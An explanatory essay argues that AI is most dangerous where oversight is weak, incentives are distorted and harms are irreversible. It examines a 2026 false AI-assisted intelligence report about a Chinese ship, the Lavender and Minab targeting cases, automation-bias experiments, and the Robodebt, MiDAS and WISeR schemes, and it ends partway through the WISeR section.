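# Whether weak oversight and irreversible consequences make some uses of AI especially dangerous

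## The claim and the terms it uses

AI systems make mistakes in every use, but most do little damage because somebody notices and corrects them. One view in AI governance is that the danger is concentrated in uses where oversight is weak, the people in charge have distorted incentives, and the consequences are irreversible. These conditions depend on how the model is used, not on the model itself, so the same chatbot may be harmless in one office and hazardous in another. An incident from 2026 illustrates the three conditions, though some more clearly than others.

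### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept it. CNN made this public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

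Their account relies on four people familiar with the episode. According to Schuler's (2026) summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a Special Operations Command analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report in the standard format. This second step apparently mattered a good deal, because it made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

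Officials investigated further and found the chatbot's mistake "only just before the planned operation", according to the CNN text reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). By then, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's text credits officials who went back over the analyst's work. The difference matters because an author rereading a report is a weaker safeguard than a second reader. The military called off the operation before anything happened at sea, and the ship continued its voyage.

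The sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately reply either. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

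The largest gap concerns the AI's part in the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials found the mistake. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, or it may have misread an ambiguous entry that a tired human could also have misread. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. If she is right, the chatbot mainly made an old kind of error harder to spot.

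### What the case shows of the three conditions

Oversight is the ability of people or institutions to notice an AI system's errors, stop them and have them corrected. It is weak when any of these steps is slow, unlikely or left to those with reason not to take it. By this definition the ship incident is mixed evidence, because oversight worked, but only at the last moment, after the analyst had missed the error and commanders had treated the report as accurate. Keating reads the analyst's lapse as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

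CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, takes that figure from the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress. Nobody has connected those vacancies to the ship, and a full staff might have made no difference to one analyst's report. Still, the reporting shows weak oversight, because the mistake was caught late and the military has no common procedure that would make an earlier catch likely next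 time.

Distorted incentives are harder to establish. Incentives are distorted when those who decide how AI is used gain from its use but suffer little of the harm its errors cause. The reporting does show pressure for speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy and promised in a speech to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". After the CNN story, three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence. In the letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they expressed concern that agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. They also accused Hegseth's department of harassing a leading AI vendor that was reluctant to let the military use its products in fully autonomous lethal operations. If that is true, the department harassed a supplier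 for being cautious, and such treatment distorts incentives.

These are accusations, however, and the three senators are senior Democrats criticising a Republican administration. Officials say they are moving fast because the United States cannot afford to fall behind in case it must one day fight China or another adversary with better AI. If that danger is real, speed benefits the public too, so pressure for speed does not by itself show a distortion. Showing one would require knowing who stood to gain from getting the report out quickly, and whether the people pushing adoption would have faced any consequences for a wrongful boarding. None of the accounts includes this information, so for now the reporting only suggests that this condition was met. The senators asked for the relevant inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the two incidents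 named in their letter, and such an inquiry could settle part of the question.

An irreversible consequence is a harm that cannot be undone or adequately compensated within a period that matters to those harmed. A government can apologise for a wrongful boarding and pay for the delay, but it cannot reverse the deaths if the boarding turns into a firefight, let alone a war between two nuclear powers. No such harm occurred here, and The Maritime Executive calls the actual outcome a misuse of resources. The reporting shows that one was possible, but this needs careful wording. The often-repeated remark that the report "almost started a war" is the judgement of one anonymous source. CNN says more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict, and nobody has said how probable that was.

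### A deployment domain is a setting plus a task

The danger of AI should be judged by deployment domain, meaning a setting together with the task AI performs there, rather than by whole sector. Calling military AI dangerous is too coarse to be useful. According to CNN, officials want AI in nearly every facet of military and intelligence work, from choosing targets for strikes to managing budgets and supply chains. These uses serve the same government and may rely on the same chatbot, but they have little else in common.

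When an AI that transcribes old handwritten files for a military archive misreads a name, any later reader can correct the copy from the original page, and in most cases nobody has been harmed in the meantime. When an AI in the same military helps choose targets, an error may lead to a strike before anyone has checked it. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in the early part of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for picking bombing targets, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10% of the time. An archive could tolerate that error rate because its copies can be corrected later.

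The two tasks are harder to separate than the example suggests. According to Keating, a US strike on the first day of the Iran war hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that day, in a barrage that the military coordinated through Maven, Palantir's command system. The likely cause was outdated data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not share information. How far AI contributed is still disputed, but the failures were in record-keeping, dull work that looks safe on its own.

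So the task has to include what people do with the output. A transcription kept in an archive moves into a different domain if somebody loads it into a targeting database, and the checks that were good enough for the archive are no longer good enough. In the case of the Chinese ship, asking a chatbot about a cargo manifest was close to clerical work, and in a shipping office a wrong answer would have led to a few phone calls. It became dangerous when the answer went into a standard report that went to people who could order a boarding.

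### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Comparing domains requires a measure of danger. Likelihood is the chance that a use of AI leads to a harmful error. Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, added up over all uses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI transcribes 1,000 archive pages and gets 5% of them wrong, and that each bad page takes up ten minutes of a clerk's time. The expected harm is 50 errors and a little over eight hours of work. Suppose another AI recommends 1,000 targets and gets 0.2% of them wrong, and that each wrongful strike kills ten people. The expected harm is two errors and 20 deaths. The targeting system is far more dangerous even though it errs one twenty-fifth as often, so accuracy figures alone are a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

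Weak oversight raises the likelihood that an error travels far enough to hurt someone. Distorted incentives raise it too, since people who do not bear the consequences of errors have less reason to prevent them or look for them. Irreversibility raises the severity, because nothing done later can reduce the harm. The measure is of limited use for an event like a war between the United States and China, because nobody has a usable estimate of the likelihood, and multiplying a guess by an enormous severity only produces another guess.

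### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI is most dangerous where the three conditions hold can mean several things, and evidence that supports one meaning may have no bearing on another.

The weakest version of the claim is that each condition raises expected harm, all else being equal. CNN reported that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems under different safety procedures, which would make it possible to test this claim. One could compare two commands with similar chatbots and workloads, only one of which has a second analyst trace every claim to its source. If false reports spread equally far in both, that would count against the claim about oversight. To test the effect of incentives, one could compare units whose leaders win credit for adopting AI quickly with units whose leaders also answer for its errors.

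A harm that nobody can repair is worse, almost by definition. But people may also take more care with irreversible actions, and it is an open question whether that care makes the harm unlikely enough to offset its greater severity. Evidence that it usually does would undercut even this modest version of the claim.

A stronger version says that the conditions together raise expected harm by more than the sum of what each would add alone. The invented numbers give some reason to expect this. A reviewer who stops half of all errors saves the archive about four hours and saves the targets ten lives, so removing that reviewer does far more harm where errors kill. But people may check more carefully when the stakes are high. Officials did go back to the ship report just before an armed operation, perhaps because of the gravity of what they were about to do, although nobody has said so. If that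 is the general pattern, oversight will seldom be weakest where consequences are hardest to reverse, and the conditions together may add less harm than the sum of what each would add alone.

Deciding between these possibilities requires cases with one condition, with two and with all three, including the many in which nothing went wrong. A list of disasters is not enough, because an investigator who looks hard enough at any disaster will find a check that somebody skipped. For the same reason, one near miss cannot establish the stronger version of the claim. The senators asked investigators to determine whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, and an answer would be more useful here than further detail about the ship.

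The last version is a recommendation that governments deal first with the domains where all three conditions hold. It does not depend on the stronger claim about combination, because a domain with all three conditions will tend to be more dangerous than a similar domain with one, even if the effects only add up. The recommendation could still be wrong if both of the other versions were true. Regulators may have little power in the worst domains (military secrecy is an obvious obstacle), so the same effort might prevent more harm elsewhere. A domain with only one of the conditions may also affect so many people that its total harm is larger.

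Evidence for the recommendation would therefore have to cover what intervention achieves as well as where the danger lies. It would also have to show that the three conditions identify harmful domains better than a simpler ranking, such as one based only on severity or on the number of people exposed. If a simpler ranking worked as well, governments could use it and would not need to judge anyone's incentives.

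## How weak oversight lets errors persist

An error in an AI system's output does little lasting damage if someone sees it, understands what is wrong, has the authority to stop it, uses that authority and gets the system corrected. Oversight needs all five steps, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed 59% of the time.

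Detection time, the period between an error and the moment someone notices and stops it, also matters. Suppose an AI in a benefits office makes 200 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If a clerk stops the fault after one day, four people will have received a wrong decision, compared with 360 after 90 days.

### Five steps and how each fails

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan. Such a tool might miss a bleed.

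A radiologist can correct an AI tool's mistake only after seeing some sign of it. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring gets worse when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across several computer systems. A radiologist who opens only the scans the tool has flagged will never see the one it missed. People also monitor poorly during long stretches of passive watching because their attention fades.

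A radiologist can see a sign that an AI tool is failing and still misread it. If the tool flags few brain bleeds in a month, the radiologist may assume that few patients had them, whereas a colleague who compared the tool's results with later diagnoses for hundreds of patients would recognise that it had become less accurate. Software that explains its own outputs helps less than one might hope, since an explanation does not guarantee that the reader understands the system.

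Authority means having both permission and a practical way to act. A trainee may not be allowed to overrule an AI tool, or the tool may have moved a patient to the back of the queue hours before anyone opens the scan. Some organisations make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which Gaube and colleagues warn creates an illusion of human control.

People with the authority to overrule a machine do not always use it. Overruling takes time, and managers may reward staff for accepting the machine's outputs quickly. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests another reason. In its experiment, participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment concerned feelings of responsibility and did not test how well participants caught errors,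 but people who feel they cannot affect the outcome probably have less reason to step in.

The last step is correction. When a radiologist rewrites a report because an AI tool missed a bleed, that patient benefits, but the tool will keep missing similar bleeds unless somebody tells the people who can retrain or withdraw it.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) count oversight as effective "if and only if" the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in the ways that matter. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their effects. Self-control, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains it, means acting autonomously and staying focused on the task. Fitting intentions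 means being willing to make the effort the role requires.

These conditions match most of the five steps. Epistemic access covers seeing and understanding, causal power covers authority, and self-control and intentions determine whether the person acts. The conditions leave out correcting the system, because the definition describes the person overseeing it and not the organisation around them. "If and only if" is also a strong claim. An attentive and well-meaning reviewer who knows the system and can switch it off may still overlook a particular error.

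Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That standard is closer to what the public cares about but harder to check. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a reviewer has an off switch and enough training, but measuring whether oversight reduces harm means waiting for errors or planting some.

### The user, the organisation and the outside world

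Oversight has three layers. The innermost is the person using the system. The middle layer is the organisation's own checks, such as second reviewers, lawyers and auditors. The outermost is bodies the organisation does not control, including courts, inspectors, legislatures and the press.

The user can often stop a mistake before it takes effect, and so can a second reviewer who reads the output in time. Outside bodies nearly always step in after the mistake has taken effect, when they can compensate victims, punish wrongdoing and force changes that prevent further errors.

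Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three types. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers retrain the AI or redesign the task, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. A hospital could employ all of these people itself, and the paper's example of compliance oversight is a hospital officer who uses patient reports to require retraining. The framework is useful for planning who does what, but a management determined to keep a faulty tool could weaken all three types, so courts and newspapers matter because they don't work for that management.

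Adding a layer of oversight helps only if it catches errors that the other layers miss. If a user misses 20% of errors and a reviewer independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. But if the reviewer looks at the same screen and has already read the user's conclusion, the two may miss nearly the same errors, so close to 20% still get through. Two overseers can also each leave the work to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

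### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have measured how much automation bias weakens users' own checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Some also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted instruments that were always right.

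Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled experts in many cases they would probably have got right alone.

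In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify objects in a national security setting, with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make some officers worse at overseeing AI.

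None of these studies measured how often an intelligence officer will approve a bad target. The participants did not face wartime pressure, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The mammography test also contained far more errors than a good system would make, and people may be even less watchful when errors are rare. A system can also prevent more mistakes than it causes. But the experiments do show that a person who reviews an AI's output is not an independent check on it, at least if they see the output before forming their own view.

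### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli military in Gaza, is a clear example of nominal human review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, often just checking that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could review 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

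Such a check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it cannot show whether a man is a militant. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officers had causal power, because they could refuse a target, but very little epistemic access.

According to Abraham, the 10% error rate that Keating cites came from the army's own check of a sample, after which the army approved wide use of the system. If that is right, the army knew roughly how common the errors were and accepted them. Ten per cent of 37,000 people is 3,700. Abraham also reported that the army did not require officers to examine why Lavender had picked someone. The brief reviews may therefore owe more to policy than to automation bias, and training officers to be more sceptical would not have changed that policy.

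The Israeli army disputes much of this. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software helped analysts handle information about possible targets, but they disagree on whether it effectively chose people and how much checking followed. The officers' accounts are anonymous but numerous and detailed, and the army's rule does not prove that analysts examined each target independently. Only the army's approval records could show how long analysts spent on each name.

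### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts run as high as 175. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the legal journal Just Security explains that only the United States appears to use Tomahawks in this war. Reuters first reported that an initial American inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, and Stewart and Zengerle (2026) repeated that finding in May.

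The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the compound's perimeter, but a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. US Central Command nevertheless "created the target coordinates for the strike using outdated data", according to Futurism's summary of the preliminary finding. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's top priorities. This may help explain why nobody had updated the entry.

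Years before the Minab school strike, an analyst noted changes at the site, but the note never led to a correction in the data that Central Command used, according to The Decoder. Three sources also told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, people noticed the risk, but officials did not use their authority to address it.

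There was one more chance to catch the error just before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that human reviewers normally check targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. Without an older image beside the new one, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

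AI's role is much less certain. The Decoder writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was built into the Maven command system and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti's sources say that the compound would have come from a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. They think AI might even have prevented the strike, because comparing images or doing a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

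Officials told The New York Times that the cause was ultimately human error, whatever the inquiry found about AI. That may be true, but AI also affected the people involved. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and a staff that can plan 1,000 strikes in a day also has to review 1,000 targets. If 50 reviewers each work 12 hours, they can spend six hours on each of 100 targets, but only 36 minutes on each of 1,000.

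Nobody has shown that this is what happened in Minab. If the compound had been on the list for years, analysts had plenty of time to correct the entry before the war, and AI did not reduce that time. Reviewers may have run short of time in the last two days, or they may have done a long review that relied on the wrong data. The old record and the missed note are well supported. The claims that an AI selected the school, or that the speed of the campaign prevented a check, are conjecture until somebody publishes the target's history and the log of who reviewed it. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the strike in March, Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, citing the pending investigation.

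### Secrecy and the outer layer

Outsiders cannot see that log because it belongs to a secret programme. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, analyses this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). An AI system is a black box because even its users often cannot explain its outputs. National security agencies are also black boxes because classification hides their work from the public. When such an agency uses AI, most outsiders cannot see the decision, and the insiders who can may be unable to explain it.

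Every outside body depends on information that secrecy cuts off. A court needs a plaintiff who knows what happened to them and who did it. Legislators have to know that a system exists before they can ask about its error rate, and a journalist needs a source who will risk a career or a prosecution. The public learned of the false report about the Chinese ship only because four people talked to CNN months later. The problem is not confined to the United States. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raises similar concerns about secrecy and weak safeguards in Britain, as well as about the armed forces' reliance on private contractors.

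Defenders of secret programmes reply that a programme can be hidden from the public and still have oversight. The programmes have their own lawyers and inspectors general, and legislative committees can read classified material. These people know more than any journalist could, and they can oversee the programmes without telling an enemy which sites the military plans to hit.

The Minab strike supports part of this reply. Military lawyers do scrutinise Central Command's target list, and Albergotti's experts said the military would have taken the site off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Within two weeks, an internal inquiry had traced the strike to American forces and outdated data. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general outside Central Command, according to Egypt Independent.

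The lawyers' review, however, was only as reliable as the record they reviewed. Congress had also created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, but Hegseth cut it back sharply soon after taking office in 2025, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A fully staffed office might also have missed the school, but the cuts show that people can often shrink the internal checks that are supposed to restrain them.

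The military had evidence almost immediately that its strike in Iran had hit the site of a school, an official told the Associated Press (2026), but more than 120 days later it had published no findings. Members of Congress say that a general submitted a first version of his report on the strike in April and that Central Command has held it since. Officers of that command had created the coordinates for the strike. In July, lawmakers were still publicly demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By mid-October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

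There are innocent explanations for part of the delay. In May a US commander said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and publishing details of how the military selects such targets could help Iran. Those reasons justify removing passages from a report more than withholding all of it, and they have nothing to do with an election.

The UN mission had no more success from outside, writing to Washington three times without getting a reply, according to Shalev. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that in September the mission nevertheless included the school strike among possible American war crimes.

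One case is not enough to judge how well internal oversight works in general. When an inspector general stops a bad programme, the success usually stays secret, so failures are overrepresented in the public record. Committees may also have received classified briefings that nobody has mentioned. Even so, the internal bodies in this case found the cause quickly but could not get the findings published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the military has corrected its other old records.

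### What repairs oversight

When an organisation delays an account of its own mistakes, the obvious remedy is an independent investigation. The Minab case suggests that appointing an outsider is not enough if the command under investigation can withhold the result. The investigator also needs access to the records and the right to publish the findings, with secret passages removed. Outsiders without that access can still establish who died, but not why the school was still on a target list. The research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* contrasts this work with the Pentagon's silence.

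Aviation offers the best-known model of independent oversight. In the United States, a board separate from the airlines and their regulator investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Flying has become far safer in the decades this system has operated, but aircraft, training and warning devices also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the investigations.

Incident reporting aims to find faults before they cause a disaster. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes get some protection from penalties. A comparable system for military AI could have collected the earlier errors that CNN's sources mentioned and shown other commands what to look for. But voluntary reports don't show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. Reports also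 help only if someone acts on them. The analyst's note about Minab was in effect an incident report, and it failed because nobody connected it to the relevant database.

Some experimental evidence supports giving people more time to review an AI's suggestions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that slowed people down, for example by making them wait for the AI's suggestion or decide for themselves before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that lets its staff choose the design will probably end up with a weaker check.

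Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight task with two-person crews. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. Reviewers probably need different information, not just a second person. In Minab this would have meant an old satellite image or a search for the school's website, while ten more hours with the same database entry might have changed nothing.

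According to Keating, Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This addresses the fault that apparently mattered most, but it leaves the check to the company that supplies the system. There is no public evidence yet on how many outdated entries the check catches.

The military could directly measure how often outdated target labels are caught. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could similarly run exercises that include schools and clinics still labeled as military sites, then count how many its reviewers and software find.

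## How distorted incentives produce errors and hide them

An organisation that does not suffer the consequences of its errors spends too little on preventing them, and one that profits from its errors has a reason not to look for them. Commanders may also prefer not to know how many errors their staff would miss if some were planted as a test.

### A small model of checking effort

A model with invented numbers illustrates the first effect. Suppose a deployer, meaning an organisation that puts an AI system to use, chooses how much effort x to spend on checking. The probability of an error is 1/(1+x), so checking always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. An error causes harm L, and the deployer bears a share s of it. The deployer wants to minimise its expected cost:

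x + s·L/(1+x)

The deployer adds effort x until one more unit would cost as much as it saves, which happens when (1+x)² = s·L. Suppose the harm L is 100. A deployer that bears all of it (s = 1) chooses x = 9, and the probability of an error is 10%. A deployer that bears 4% of it (s = 0.04) chooses x = 1, and the probability is 50%. The second deployer's own expected cost is 3, compared with 19 for the first, but the total expected cost, including the harm to everyone else, rises from 19 to 51.

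The share s also depends on whether anyone finds the error. If the law makes a deployer pay for 40% of the harm, but victims can prove only one error in ten, the deployer expects to pay for 4% of the harm. Deployers often hold the records that victims would need as proof.

The second effect appears if errors also bring in money. Suppose the deployer with the 4% share gains 3 from each error, perhaps by collecting a fine from an innocent person. Each error costs it 4, so its net loss is only 1, and its best choice is not to check at all. If an error earns more than 4, the deployer profits from it, and searching for past errors would only reveal money it has to pay back. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead many people to check more carefully than they have a financial reason to.

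Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the theory behind the first effect. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) covers people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they are liable for. A company with assets of 4 that causes harm of 100 can lose only 4, so it has roughly the same reason to be careful as the deployer with the 4% share. Such people and firms generally take too little care, and Shavell (2005) adds that they engage in the risky activity too often. By the same logic, a start-up with little money may release an AI product that a richer company would hold back.

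The result has exceptions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that such injurers can sometimes be too careful, but argues that this never happens when precaution only reduces the size of the harm. One reason they can be too careful is that a firm facing bankruptcy would lose its money to the victims anyway, so spending it on precaution costs the firm little.

### Robodebt

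A government can nearly always pay for its errors, but it may avoid doing so for years. In mid-2015 Australia's government launched a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme used income averaging to compare the incomes people had reported with tax office data, according to The New Daily (2023).

Averaging spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and received benefits for the other six, averaging would assign the student A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later royal commission.

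The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published under a later government, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. On the lower count, the average debt was about A$4,000, too little for most people to hire a lawyer over.

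The government was slow to correct the problem even though many people had noticed it. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals struck down averaging in numerous individual cases during those years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero.

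Ministers gained most in the early years, because they had promised to save billions of dollars and each false debt counted towards the savings. An inquiry into whether averaging was lawful would have put those savings at risk. In a preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in ensuring the scheme's legality. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission also criticised Scott Morrison, a former prime minister, for failing to investigate averaging properly when he was social services minister. Recovering overpaid benefits was a legitimate aim, but the commission concluded that Robodebt also failed economically. Taxpayers bore that loss, rather than the ministers who had approved the scheme, and it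 came years after the promised savings.

### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency applied it to claims dating back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the findings and that the system had automatically added large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The agency took pay, tax refunds and other assets from people it had wrongly accused, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022).

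MiDAS had flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and an initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet applies the 93% figure only to findings that no human had reviewed. The state has acknowledged that the system accused about 40,000 people without human supervision, according to the AI Incident Database. If 93% of those accusations were wrong, about 37,000 people were innocent, which is consistent with the plaintiffs' lawyer's estimate of more than 35,000 reversals.

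People who had been falsely accused sued for damages in 2015, and the state fought the lawsuit until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive compensation. A court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the period of false accusations ended. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people qualified, so the average payment was about $6,700 before legal fees. The settlement excluded anyone whose assets the agency had first seized before 9 March 2015, although the agency had been using MiDAS for 17 months by then.

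The state gained at first, because false accusations brought in money and it saved the cost of human review. No report cited here shows that officials wanted the accusations to be false. The errors could continue without such intent, because the agency's finances gave officials no prompt reason to check whether the accusations were true.

Both systems were simple automation (Robodebt relied on division, and MiDAS applied rules to records), so they are evidence about institutions more than about modern AI. A modern model might have detected that a student had worked for only half the year. It might also have produced errors that were harder to dispute than Robodebt's, which a victim with old payslips could check by redoing the arithmetic.

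### WISeR

An American programme in which contractors use AI has similar incentives. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, had rarely made doctors seek approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began to require approval for 13 services in six states, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). Doctors who don't ask in advance face a review before Medicare pays them.

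*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes the effect on Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. For years, Curry had driven two and a half hours each quarter to get an injection for back pain. On his February trip, he learned that he needed approval first, and he had to come back about a month later.

A private contractor in each state decides on the requests with the help of AI. The contractor earns nothing for approvals, according to the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. For each refusal that stands, the contractor can receive 25% of the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. CMS first subtracts an allowance for savings that earlier reviews would have made anyway, then adjusts the fee for quality.

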